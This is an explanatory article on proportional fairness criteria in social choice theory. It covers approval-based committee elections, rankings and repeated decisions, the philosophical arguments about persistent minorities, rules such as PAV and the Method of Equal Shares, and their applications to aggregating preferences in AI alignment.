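# Proportionality and fairness criteria for combining the preferences of people who disagree

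## Voters, types and the parts of a fairness criterion

Proportionality is the principle that a group's influence on a joint decision should match its size. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The familiar case is a parliament where a party with a fifth of the votes gets about a fifth of the seats. The same problem arises wherever one procedure has to serve people who want different things, such as when a department hires one colleague a year or a city divides a budget among projects. A fairness criterion for such a procedure states how much of the result each group of like-minded people can claim.

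Doing what most people support gives no such assurance. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) describe the standard bad case, in which the same 51% of voters report the same opinion in every round of voting. Every decision then goes their way, and the other 49% can at most break ties. A rule that lets a fixed majority win every dispute is majoritarian. Designers of AI systems took up these questions because fitting one model of "what people prefer" to the judgments of people who disagree already aggregates their preferences, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

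### Types, profiles and rules

*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) includes a small election that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. An academic society must choose a four-person steering committee from seven candidates, a to g. Each of its twelve members names the candidates they approve. Three members approve a and b, three approve a and c, and two approve a and d. One member approves b, c and f. Of the last three, one approves only e, one only f, and one only g.

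A *voter type* consists of all voters with the same preferences and counts as one unit. The society's twelve voters form seven types. A type's *share*, written α, is its fraction of the population, so the type that approves a and b has a share of 3/12, or one quarter. The *profile* lists every type with its preferences and share. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns a profile into one collective outcome, here a committee.

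Grouping voters into types discards information about who cast which ballot. Anonymity justifies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists it as the condition that the decision stays the same if voters swap ballots. Under an anonymous rule, the decision depends only on how many voters cast each ballot, which can be calculated from the shares when the size of the electorate is given.

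A type can be a criterion rather than a group of people. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) starts from a set of rankings whose weights add up to one. The weights can be shares of voters, or the importance a traveller gives to different ways of sorting hotels, such as 60% for price and 40% for user ratings. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the moral argument presumably differs, because a ranking by price cannot be treated unfairly.

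In this formal sense, a rule is a table that pairs every possible profile with an outcome. Two people voting on two alternatives can produce four profiles, and each profile can lead to the first alternative, the second, or a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. With three people there are 6,561. Most of these rules are absurd, and criteria are used to exclude them.

### What voters report

Voters can express their preferences in several formats. The society's members used *approval sets*, in which each voter separates the candidates they approve from the rest. If the committee is a, b, c and f, a member who approved a and b has two approved winners, and the member who approved only g has none. Approval sets are easy to fill in, but they don't show whether a voter objects to the remaining candidates or has no view of them. When a group makes a series of decisions, each voter submits one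 approval set per round and may change it between rounds.

A *ranking* puts all the items in order. Suppose one voter ranks x above y above z and another ranks y above x above z. They disagree about the order of x and y but agree about the other two pairs, so their *pairwise agreement* is two out of three. Statisticians call this count Kendall tau similarity. A ranking of m items contains m(m−1)/2 pairs, or 21 for seven items.

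A voter with a *scoring vector* gives weights to the features of items instead of judging each item directly. Suppose two hotels score 0.9 and 0.4 for comfort, and 0.2 and 0.8 for cheapness. A voter who weights comfort at 3 and cheapness at 1 gives the hotels 2.9 and 2.0 points, and so ranks the first one higher. A voter with the opposite weights gives them 1.5 and 2.8 points and ranks the second one higher. Only the proportions between the weights matter, since doubling them all changes no ranking. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies voters of this kind, who must agree on one collective scoring vector that then ranks one random *batch* of items after another.

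The richer formats can be translated into the poorer ones. A scoring vector yields a ranking of any batch, including items that no voter has yet seen. A ranking can be treated as an approval set over ordered pairs. A voter who ranks x above y above z "approves" x over y, x over z and y over z. Lederer uses this second translation to apply criteria from committee elections to rankings, with the added constraint that the chosen pairs must together form a ranking.

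### Four questions for any criterion

Describing fairness criteria for committees, rankings and repeated decisions by the same four parts removes much of the apparent difference between them. The parts are how a criterion measures satisfaction, what it entitles each group to, what it averages over, and what it takes a minimum over.

*Satisfaction* is usually a count of approved winners, approved decisions or agreed pairs. These counts are crude; pairwise agreement, for instance, gives a disagreement over first place the same weight as one over last place. When a group's members have different ballots, a criterion must also specify how to measure the group's satisfaction. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, one voter approves a and b in each of eight rounds, another approves a and c, and together they are half the electorate. The decisions are b twice, c twice, and four alternatives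 that neither voter approves. If a decision counts for the pair whenever at least one of them approves it, the pair gets four of the eight decisions, in proportion to its size. But each voter approves only two. Chandak and colleagues therefore also define stricter criteria, under which at least one member of the group must individually approve four decisions.

*Entitlement* is the satisfaction that a type or group is due under a criterion. Under proportionality, it is the type's or group's share multiplied by the total satisfaction available. Seven items form 21 pairs, so a ranking with a weight of 10% is entitled to 2.1 pairs, which Lederer rounds down to two.

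Rounding down can determine whether a committee satisfies a fairness criterion. Lackner and Skowron describe 100 voters who elect a committee of three. 66 voters approve a, b and c, another 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. The committee of a, b and c leaves 34 voters without a candidate they approve, and Lackner and Skowron call a, b and d more proportional. But 33% of three seats is 0.99 of a seat, which rounds down to zero, so a criterion that rounds down allows a, b and c unless the supporter of e switches to d.

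Entitlements need not depend on the number of voters. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting (2024)* describes a criterion for lotteries over public projects. Under this criterion, a voter who likes three of ten projects should have at least a 3/10 chance of getting one of them, however many other voters there are.

How finely a rule can divide things up depends on what the criterion averages over. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) allows the outcome to be a mixture, such as a lottery or a timetable that shares out broadcasting hours. A tenth of the population with identical tastes can then have exactly what it likes a tenth of the time, without rounding. In a series of decisions, the criterion averages over rounds. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) gives a four-round example in which two voters always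 approve a, while the other two both approve d in the first two rounds and then approve different alternatives from each other. Choosing a every time gives the first pair everything, whereas the sequence d, d, a, a gives each of the four voters two decisions out of four. With a fixed scoring vector, the criterion averages over random batches. A committee elected once offers nothing to average over, so the sharing has to take place within the committee.

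A type's *proportionality level* is its satisfaction divided by its entitlement. A criterion of this family requires the *minimum* level among the types to be at least 1, so that even the type that does worst gets its due.

Dividing each type's satisfaction by its entitlement makes a large difference to the outcome. Suppose 90% of the members of a club want only chess evenings and 10% want only film evenings. The max-min criterion, which ranks outcomes by the satisfaction of the worst-off type, takes the minimum without this division and so splits the evenings equally. If satisfaction is divided by entitlement first, nine evenings in ten go to chess.

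A minimum can also be taken over batches or over whole profiles, and the result depends on whether one averages before or after taking it. If one type gets double its due in one batch and nothing in the next, while a second type gets the reverse, each gets its due on average, but in each batch one of them gets nothing.

| What the group decides | Satisfaction | Entitlement of a group with share α | Averaged over | Minimum over |
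|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee of k | approved winners | α × k, rounded down | nothing | groups that agree |
| One ranking of m items | agreed pairs | α × m(m−1)/2, rounded down | nothing | types, or arbitrary groups |
| A lottery or timetable | chance or time of a liked outcome | α | the lottery or timetable | individuals, types or coalitions |
| A series of T decisions | approved decisions | α × T, rounded down | rounds | groups that agree |
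| A fixed scoring vector | agreed pairs | α × m(m−1)/2 | batches of m items | types |

The entries for committees and series of decisions assume a group that agrees on enough candidates, or in every round; weaker agreement earns less.

### Whom the guarantee protects

The last column involves a choice that is at least as political as it is mathematical. The simplest option is to protect *types*, meaning groups of voters with identical preferences. Types can be identified from the ballots alone, but voters rarely have identical preferences when the ballot is at all detailed. When Baharav and colleagues tested their rules on the preferences of 404 people about kidney exchange, each person had a different scoring vector, so each was a separate type with a claim to 1/404 of the pairs. Under such a criterion, 200 people who very nearly agreed would each have a claim of that size, but they would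 have no joint claim to about half the pairs.

Another option is to *name the groups in advance*, by country, age or religion. Researchers sometimes have to do this because their data are limited. Chandak and colleagues worked with the Moral Machine, a survey in which people around the world judged dilemmas for driverless cars. As Peters explains, each respondent had compared only 14 pairs of outcomes, too few to learn one person's preferences, so the researchers trained one model per country and treated each country as a voter. This removed any disagreement within a country before the voting began.

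Checking a model's predictions only for the population as a whole can miss errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer some option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the overall 50% exactly. Checking finer groups would catch the error, but each would have fewer respondents.

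Named groups also need weights, and it is not obvious that larger groups should get more. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model's predictions for demographic groups using weights that rose with group size, equal weights, and weights that fell with group size. Equal weights matched the surveyed opinions best overall, but this result concerns predictive accuracy and does not settle how much weight a large group deserves.

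The most demanding option is to protect *every coalition that happens to agree*, without listing the coalitions in advance. *Proportionally Fair Clustering (2019)* applies this idea to sorting n people into k clusters, each with a representative centre. Any n/k of them may object if some other centre would be closer to every one of them. In committee elections, a coalition agrees if its members have approved candidates in common.

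The steering committee has twelve voters and four seats, so three voters are worth one seat. The two members who approved a and d are too few to claim a seat as a type, but with any other supporter of a they form a coalition of three that agrees on a candidate and can therefore claim one. Guarantees for coalitions are harder to meet. Lederer's main rule gives each ranking its share but fails the corresponding test for arbitrary groups of rankings, so Lederer had to design a second rule for that test.

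### One outcome, one profile, every profile

"Proportional" can describe a committee, a rule's performance in one election, or the rule in general. For example, the rule that elects the candidates with the most approvals elects a, b and c in the academic society, and then has to break a tie between d and f. However the tie is broken, every candidate whom three or more members agree on is elected, so the committee is fair and the rule performs well on this profile.

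Lackner and Skowron also describe 100 voters in five blocs of 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2, who elect a committee of ten. Each bloc approves its own candidates, and the largest bloc has ten of them. The same rule gives all ten seats to the bloc of 60 and none to the bloc of 20, which could claim two, so it fails the criterion regardless of how it performs in the society. Lederer likewise defines a criterion as a property of a single ranking, and a rule satisfies it only if the ranking it selects has that property on every profile.

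When decisions are repeated, the middle level, a rule on one profile, has to be considered separately. One collective scoring vector produces a different ranking for each batch. A type may get nothing from a single ranking and still get its full share on average over the batches, so the average describes how the rule treats the profile, not how any one ranking treats it.

A *worst-case guarantee* covers every profile, so a single bad profile is enough to refute it. A method that fails the guarantee may still work well in ordinary use. Baharav and colleagues prove that taking the arithmetic mean of the voters' scoring vectors leaves a minority with no agreement at all on some profiles. On their three original datasets, where people's preferences were fairly similar, the same method gave every type at least its due.

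## Arguments for and against giving groups a proportional share

The definitions above specify how much a group would get under proportionality, but not whether it has a moral claim to that much. Several rival rules have serious defenders. Suppose that 100 people face ten yes/no decisions, each of which matters equally to everyone. The same 60 people want yes every time, and the other 40 want no. A person's satisfaction is the number of decisions that go their way, so if the majority wins k decisions, each of its members has a satisfaction of k and each member of the minority has 10 − k.

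### Five rules for the same ten decisions

Under majority rule, the 60 win all ten decisions. They also win all ten if the rule is to maximise total satisfaction. If the majority wins k decisions, the total is 60k + 40(10 − k), or 400 + 20k, so each decision that moves from the minority to the majority adds 20. The two rules agree here only because the stakes are equal. If each member of the minority cared twice as much about one decision as each member of the majority did, winning it would give the minority 80 units of satisfaction, against 60 for the majority if it won. The minority would then win that decision under the rule that maximises the total, but would still lose it under majority rule.

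The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of the sum in the 1950s. He imagined someone choosing between social arrangements without knowing which member of society they will be, with an equal chance of being each. In this example, that person expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 wins under majority rule, and 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 wins if the groups split the decisions six to four. Anyone who cares only about the expected number of wins will prefer majority rule.

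John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that people choosing the basic principles of their society should not gamble in this way and should make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to the ten decisions, this max-min reasoning gives each side five. Rawls himself applied it to a society's main institutions and to goods such as income, not to wins in votes. Max-min ignores group size, so even a single dissenter among 100 people would get five of the ten decisions.

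Proportionality gives the majority six decisions and the minority four. Maximising *Nash welfare*, a measure that grew out of the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, gives the same split. Nash welfare multiplies satisfactions instead of adding them, with each type's satisfaction raised to the power of its share. If the majority wins k of the ten decisions, the product is k^0.6 × (10 − k)^0.4. Its logarithm, 0.6 ln k + 0.4 ln(10 − k), peaks where 0.6/k = 0.4/(10 − k), so k = 6. More generally, a majority with a share of α wins αT of T decisions. The product is about 5.10 at six and four, 5.00 at five and five, 4.99 at seven and three, and zero if the minority wins nothing. Without the weights, the product would be k(10 − k), which peaks at five and five.

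| Rule | Split with 60 against 40 | Total satisfaction | Split with 90 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 and 0 | 600 | 10 and 0 |
| Largest sum | 10 and 0 | 600 | 10 and 0 |
| Max-min | 5 and 5 | 500 | 5 and 5 |
| Nash welfare | 6 and 4 | 520 | 9 and 1 |
| Proportionality | 6 and 4 | 520 | 9 and 1 |

Most of these rules apply a function to each person's interests and add up the results, a family of criteria that Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) consider in *Democracy and Proportionality*. If the function is a straight line, the criterion is the plain sum. If the function flattens out, a gain counts for less the more a person already has. In the 60/40 example, a square root gives the two groups seven and three wins, a logarithm gives six and four, and functions that flatten still faster approach five and five. So a follower of Harsanyi could accept the proportional split by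 arguing that a person's tenth win improves their life less than their first. The example rules this out by assuming that every win is equally valuable, so the sum and proportionality conflict there.

### The persistent-minority argument

The usual case for proportionality starts from the complaint of people who always lose. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People with equal standing in a group should have equal influence over its decisions.
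2. Under majority rule, the members of a permanent minority have no influence.
3. If each person has equal influence, a subgroup's influence grows in step with its numbers.
4. So 40% of the people should settle about 40% of the disputes.

The political theorist Peter Jones argued for proportionality in 1983 with an example that Saunders (2010) adapts in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. Three-quarters of a society care only about economic efficiency, and one quarter would give up some efficiency for beauty and a clean environment. If four decisions set these aims against each other, it seems unfair for the larger group to win all four. But tossing a coin each time would give the smaller group two wins on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Saunders concludes that fairness here requires proportionality.

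Real elections can produce permanent minorities. Guinier (1994), in *The Tyranny of the Majority*, describes a voting rights case in Phillips County, Arkansas, where Black residents were 53% of the population but 44% of the electorate. Countywide elections required an absolute majority, with a run-off if nobody reached it, and voting followed racial lines. A Black candidate could lead the first round when white voters split their support, then lose the run-off. No Black candidate had won a countywide election that century. One defeated white candidate told Sam Whitfield, a Black rival, that Whitfield was the best qualified but that a white farmer could not publicly support him and stay in the county. Guinier argues that 56% of the electorate held all the power.

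#### Should influence be equal?

*Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues from fairness that political power should be distributed equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that power should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much the decision affects their interests, and so should be equal only when stakes are roughly equal. If a whole nation votes on a village's local affairs, everyone has equal power, but the villagers have little control over their own lives.

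Weighting decisions by their stakes changes what counts as a fair share, but each group still gets one. Suppose one of the ten decisions matters as much to everyone as the other nine together. If each small decision counts as one unit of importance, there are 18 units to divide, and the majority's 60% is 10.8. The majority could take the large decision and two small ones, worth 11 units, and leave the minority the other seven. Counting decisions alone would miss that this split is close to proportional. However, somebody has to measure the stakes, and people have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore tie stakes to people's interests and do not give people extra power merely because they feel strongly.

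They propose a majority vote in which each person's vote is weighted by their stake. Despite its name, their principle does not by itself support a six-four split. When stakes are equal, the 60 outvote the 40 on every decision, and the minority still gets nothing. Suppose instead that people vote on whole packages of ten decisions, and that the value of a package to each person is the logarithm of the number of decisions their side wins, so that extra wins count for less. In a vote between a seven-three split and a six-four split, the majority's total weight is 60 × ln(7/6), about 9.2, and the minority's is 40 × ln(4/3), about 11.5. The minority can win this vote, but only because the weights take account of how much each side already has.

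#### Does a permanent minority have no influence?

Saunders imagines nine voters, five of whom always vote together. The other four sometimes get what they want, when the five happen to want it too, but their votes never make a difference.

Some defenders of majority rule, whom Su (2019) calls pure proceduralists in *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, reply that this measures influence in the wrong way. They count every possible combination of votes and ask how often one person's vote would be decisive. With nine voters, the other eight can vote in 256 ways, and in 70 of these they split four against four. Every voter therefore has the same 27% chance of being decisive, so on this view nobody has a complaint about equality. If they are right, the argument fails, because permanent minorities are unlucky but still have equal influence. But the 27% figure treats all 256 combinations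 as equally likely. Once the five vote as a bloc, each of the other four has no chance of being decisive. It is hard to see why the four, who know about the bloc, should accept a figure that ignores it.

The pure proceduralist has a better case when majorities shift. Suppose a different group of 60 forms at random on each of the ten decisions. Majority rule then gives everyone six wins on average, which is more than the minority gets under any of the splits in the table. Winners also have a reason for restraint, since they may need the losers' goodwill later. Guinier, in *Tests of Political Fairness*, objects to winner-take-all majority rule where it does not ensure reciprocity. Saunders thinks majority rule may well be preferable when the majority's membership is fluid. The argument for proportional shares therefore applies only to groups that stay on opposite sides.

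Su suggests that people who lose every vote can still have influence, because they can also affect decisions by persuading others. On this view, a permanent minority lacks assurance that anyone is listening. It doesn't need a share of the wins, but the state should have to provide a channel that guarantees it reasoned answers. Saunders's discussion suggests a problem with this view, since a secure majority has little incentive to seek the minority's support. If each side's share of the wins depended on its numbers, both sides would gain from every person they persuaded.

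#### Should influence follow numbers?

Even if excluding the minority is wrong, it does not follow that the minority should get exactly four decisions. Su reports that the philosopher Thomas Christiano asks for a threshold level of satisfaction, enough for persistent losers to see that society treats them as equals. One or two wins might meet that threshold.

Taking turns also differs from proportionality. Guinier describes reading a magazine with her four-year-old son. In one picture, four children wanted to play tag and two wanted to play hide-and-seek. Her son expected them to play both, starting with tag. His appealing answer gives each side one game, as max-min would, whereas a proportional schedule would have two games of tag for each game of hide-and-seek.

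An argument for proportional shares must also explain why an equal split is wrong. Saunders draws on a debate about whether to rescue one person or five others. The philosopher John Taurek proposed tossing a coin, to give everyone the same chance of survival. T. M. Scanlon objected that the extra people in the larger group could reasonably reject a procedure that gave their presence no weight. The same objection applies to max-min in the voting example. If 30 people move from the minority to the majority, making it 90 against 10, the split remains five and five. But Scanlon concluded that one should save the larger number, which is the counterpart of majority rule. Proportionality gives weight to each extra person without letting the larger group take everything. This makes it an attractive compromise, though not the only way to count people equally.

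Kenneth May's 1952 theorem is often cited in support of majority rule. May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only determinate rule that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets one extra vote break a tie. A six-four split of decisions violates these conditions if one applies them to each decision separately, because the same 60 votes win one decision and lose another. Saunders points out that the theorem does not cover rules that use chance. It also does not cover rules for a whole series of decisions, under which a side that gains supporters can win more decisions.

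Someone who sees only one decision, in which 40 people prevailed over 60, cannot tell whether the whole series of decisions was fair. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call concerns like this kind of fairness inseparable, because what they require in one case depends on what happens in others. AI researchers often learn people's values by asking them to choose between two outputs, one case at a time. Flanigan and Si show that this method can remove all trace of strongly inseparable concerns.

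### From influence to satisfaction

The persistent-minority argument is about influence, whereas the criteria in this literature measure satisfaction. The two are equivalent when the groups disagree about everything, but they can differ greatly when the groups partly agree. If we add ten decisions on which all 100 people want the same thing, the minority's 40% entitlement is eight of the 20 decisions. It already gets ten from the undisputed decisions, so the majority can win every dispute without violating proportionality. Maximizing Nash welfare gives the minority two of the ten disputed decisions, so the majority gets what it wants on 18 decisions and the minority on 12.

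One response is to count only the issues on which the groups disagree, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) do in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* when they test whether a way of combining preferences is fair to a minority. The opposite view is that how well people's lives go is what matters, so a minority has less to complain about if it already gets half of what it wants because the majority agrees with it. The persistent-minority argument favours counting only disputes, since a minority has not influenced a decision if the majority just happened to want the same thing.

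Electing representatives adds a step between votes and decisions. In an example from *Which Majority Should Rule?* (Wodak 2024), 55 voters are split into five equal districts, and 18 of them defeat the other 37 by winning three districts by six votes to five. Guinier's remedy for places like Phillips County is cumulative voting, under which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give several to one candidate. With five seats, the 40 voters have 200 votes and can give 100 to each of two candidates. To keep either of them out, the 60 would have to give at least 100 votes to each of four candidates, but they have only 300. The minority can therefore be sure of two seats. But if the five representatives then decide by majority and vote as their supporters would, the minority loses all ten decisions by three votes to two. Guinier recognises this problem and also wants to strengthen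 minority representatives' position at later stages of the political process.

### Objections that limit the scope of proportionality

Under the sum, max-min, pure proceduralism or Christiano's threshold, the minority has no claim to exactly four decisions, even in the simple example. Other objections are compatible with that claim but would exclude certain decisions or preferences from the pool.

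Some questions have a correct answer. Suppose that each of the 100 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they split 60 against 40, the odds that the larger side is right are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or more than 3,000 to one. If the minority decided four out of ten such questions, the group would get about four wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same reasoning to show that majorities of competent, independent voters are more reliable than individuals.

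The reasoning is weaker for a permanent majority, because people who always vote together are not independent. If all 60 take their view from one source, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion. That is still no reason to divide factual answers among groups in proportion to their size, because having supporters does not make a false answer acceptable. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect input from diverse people to improve accuracy on factual questions, but suggest that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question. Many political questions involve both facts and preferences. People may disagree about a tax partly because they predict different effects and partly because they want different things.

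*Basic rights* require a different exclusion. A minority that wins four votes on street lighting and loses one on its freedom of worship may get its full numerical share and still be seriously wronged. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that rights follow from giving power to people with a stake in a decision. A person's beliefs and bodily safety mainly concern that person, so other people should have little or no say over them. On this account, the minority's worship should never have been put to a vote. *When Should the Majority Rule?* warns against treating every limit on majorities as a protection of this kind, and argues for limits that are robust but few.

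A minority may also want to harm others. Saunders replies that the Ku Klux Klan's policies are objectionable because they are unjust, and would be just as objectionable with majority support. Courts can strike down such policies before decisions are divided among groups. Saunders also considers requiring each option to have support from at least 10% of voters. This would stop a tiny group of extremists, but it would also exclude a harmless group of 5% and would not stop a dangerous group of 40%.

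A deeper objection to proportionality is that some preferences may not deserve representation at all. Graber (1996) contrasts schemes that represent all prejudices equally with James Madison's aim, in the *Federalist Papers*, of reducing the influence of any prejudice on policy. Proportionality takes preferences as given, so it cannot separate prejudices from other preferences. But if the majority decides which preferences are prejudices, it can dismiss a minority's legitimate claims. Any rule for excluding preferences therefore needs a justification that does not depend on who has more votes.

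A single yes/no decision cannot be split, so one side gets everything. Saunders proposes drawing one ballot at random, known as random dictatorship, which would give a 40% minority a 40% chance of winning but no share of the result if it lost. For a series of decisions, Saunders doubts that fixed turns would work, because groups change and each would try to have its turn when an important decision came up.

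A compromise on each decision can sometimes do better than either taking turns or drawing lots. If a middle option were worth 0.7 of a win to each side, choosing it in all ten decisions would give each side the equivalent of seven wins, which is more than either gets from a six-four split. But Saunders notes that a half-funded project can be worse for everybody than full funding or none. If the middle option were worth only 0.3 of a win, both sides would do better by dividing the decisions. Dividing them works only if each decision can stand alone. Ten votes on ten sections of one railway line are in effect a single decision, because building only six sections would serve neither side.

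## Electing several candidates: from justified representation to the core

The academic society chose its steering committee in an *approval-based committee election*, in which each of n voters submits a set of approved candidates and a rule fills k seats. The *quota*, n/k, is the number of voters per seat. In the society's election, it was three.

A larger election can show how the main fairness criteria for committees differ. Suppose 50 voters elect ten members from 13 candidates, a to m, so the quota is five voters per seat. There are five types of voter, with ten voters of each type, so each type's proportional share is two seats.

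| Type | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, b, d |
| 3 | e, f, g, h |
| 4 | e, f, g, i |
| 5 | j, k, l, m |

Ten of the 13 candidates win, so naming the three losers is enough to identify a committee.

### Five criteria, from weakest to strongest

| Losers | Approved winners per voter, types 1 to 5 | Strongest criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0, 1, 4, 4, 4 | none |
| k, l, m | 3, 3, 4, 4, 1 | JR |
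| f, g, m | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 | PJR |
| c, d, m | 2, 2, 4, 4, 3 | EJR |
| g, i, m | 3, 3, 3, 2, 3 | FJR |
| i, l, m | 3, 3, 4, 3, 2 | core |

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed a minimum standard called *justified representation* (JR). If at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters must approve a winner. The committee without a, b and c violates JR because the ten voters of type 1 all approve these three candidates and none of the three is elected.

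JR guarantees only one seat, even to a very large group. Aziz and colleagues give an example in which 100 voters elect a three-member committee. Of these voters, 98 approve the same two candidates, and the other two each approve a candidate of their own. A committee with only one of the two popular candidates still satisfies JR.

The next two criteria let large groups claim more seats. A group can claim ℓ seats if it has at least ℓ × n/k members and they all approve at least ℓ of the same candidates. Under *proportional justified representation* (PJR), which comes from *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016), the committee must then include at least ℓ candidates, each approved by at least one member of the group. If k, l and m lose, type 5 can claim two seats but approves only one winner, j, so the committee fails PJR.

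*Extended justified representation* (EJR) requires at least one member of the group to approve ℓ winners. Types 3 and 4 together have 20 voters, enough for four seats, but they agree on only three candidates (e, f and g), so they can claim three seats. If f, g and m lose, the group still has three winners between them (e, h and i), which satisfies PJR. But each voter approves only two of the three, so the committee fails EJR.

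Both criteria count only the candidates whom every member of a group approves. If c, d and m lose, types 1 and 2 have both of the candidates they agree on, and EJR is satisfied. Yet the two types together are entitled to four seats, enough to elect a, b, c and d, and every voter in the group approves three of those. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) introduced *full justified representation* (FJR) to cover such cases. If a group's share of the seats is enough to elect some set of candidates, and every member approves at least β of them, then at least one member must approve at least β winners. Here β is three, but nobody in the group approves more than two winners, so the outcome violates FJR.

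The *core* is stricter still. A coalition *blocks* a committee if it is entitled to enough seats to elect a set of candidates that every member strictly prefers, meaning that each member approves more candidates in the set than in the committee. A committee is in the core if no coalition blocks it. Suppose g, i and m lose. Voters of type 3 then have three approved winners and voters of type 4 have two. Together they are entitled to four seats, which they could fill with e, f, g and h, giving type 3 voters four approved winners and type 4 voters three. The core rules out the original committee because every member of the coalition would gain from this change. FJR allows it because the alternative guarantees each member only three approved winners, which type 3 voters already have.

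If i, l and m lose instead, no coalition can object. Voters of types 1, 2 and 3 already get every candidate they approve. Type 4 would need four seats of its own to gain and type 5 would need three, but each is entitled to only two.

### Two rules that guarantee EJR

The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed *proportional approval voting* (PAV) in 1895. A voter with one approved winner adds 1 to a committee's score, a voter with two adds 1 + 1/2, a voter with three adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, and so on. The committee with the highest score wins. In the 50-voter election, h, i and one of type 5's candidates lose under PAV, and every voter has three approved winners. Replacing one of type 5's winners with a fourth winner for type 3 would add 1/4 for each voter who gains a winner and subtract 1/3 for each who loses one.

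Aziz and colleagues prove that PAV satisfies EJR with a swap argument. Suppose a group can claim ℓ seats but none of its members approves more than ℓ − 1 winners. At least one of the candidates they agree on must have lost. Adding that candidate would raise each member's score by at least 1/ℓ, and the total by at least n/k. If one winner is removed, a voter who approves j winners, including that one, loses 1/j. Summed over the k possible removals, each voter's losses are at most 1, so all voters' losses add up to at most n. Some winner therefore contributes at most n/k. Replacing this winner with the losing candidate would raise the total, though ties need an extra step. This contradicts the assumption that the committee had the highest score.

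Only the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on guarantee groups of every size the representation they are entitled to. Aziz and colleagues show that if any weight after the first is larger, a group entitled to one seat can get no representation, and if any is smaller, a large group can get less than it is entitled to. PAV is hard to compute. A faster version adds one candidate at a time, but it can violate even JR when there are six or more seats.

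*Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019) introduced the *Method of Equal Shares* under the name Rule X. The rule gives every voter the same budget, say one unit, and sets the price of a seat at n/k units. A candidate's supporters split this price equally, except that those with too little left pay all they have. At each step, the rule elects the candidate for whom the highest payment by any supporter is lowest.

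In the 50-voter election, a seat costs five units:

1. Candidates a, b, e, f and g have 20 supporters each, who pay a quarter of a unit per seat. Types 1 and 2 are left with half a unit per voter, and types 3 and 4 with a quarter.
2. Type 1 spends the rest of its money on c, and type 2 spends the rest on d. Type 5 buys two of its own candidates at half a unit per voter.
3. Type 3 has 2.5 units left, not enough for h, and type 4 has 2.5 units left, not enough for i.

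The procedure stops with nine members, so another method has to fill the tenth seat. Choosing h produces the core committee in the table.

The method satisfies EJR. If a group can claim ℓ seats, then while every member has at least 1/ℓ of a unit left, any candidate they all agree on costs each of them at most 1/ℓ, so the rule never charges a member more than that for a winner. The first member with less than 1/ℓ left has spent more than (ℓ − 1)/ℓ in payments of at most 1/ℓ, and so must already have at least ℓ approved winners.

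PAV and Equal Shares can still treat a minority differently. In an example from Peters and colleagues, four voters fill eight seats, and all four approve the same four candidates. The first three voters also approve six others, and the fourth approves two different ones. PAV elects the four consensus candidates and gives the other four seats to the group of three. Equal Shares also elects the consensus candidates, but it gives the group three of the contested seats and the fourth voter one, because everyone has half their budget left after paying for the consensus candidates. Both committees are in the core. They reflect the two views of undisputed decisions described earlier. PAV counts consensus winners towards what the minority has received, while Equal Shares divides the remaining influence in proportion to numbers. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* proves that no rule based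 only on how many winners each voter approves can always split contested seats in proportion to numbers.

Neither PAV nor Equal Shares satisfies FJR. Peters and colleagues constructed a third rule that does, which shows that FJR is always achievable. The rule repeatedly finds the group of voters with the largest unmet claim and elects the candidates that group asks for.

### How the core question was settled

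Aziz and colleagues also asked whether every election has a committee in the core. No known rule always found one. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with three voters and 18 seats in which PAV elects a committee outside the core. Voters 1 and 2 both approve the same ten candidates and one more each, while voter 3 approves eight others. PAV elects the ten shared candidates and all eight of voter 3's. But voters 1 and 2 are two thirds of the voters, which entitles them to 12 seats. They could fill these with the 12 candidates they approve between them, and each would then have 11 approved winners instead of ten.

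Researchers had answered the question only for restricted cases. In 2025, Dominik Peters proved that a core committee exists whenever there are at most eight seats or at most 15 candidates. The 2026 paper on voter types covered elections with up to seven voter types, each of any size, and *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) added elections with eight equally weighted voters. In *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) searched for a counterexample by computer and found none with up to seven candidates. Every such election had a committee for which each possible objection fell short of the support it needed by at least 1/(k(k+1)) of the electorate.

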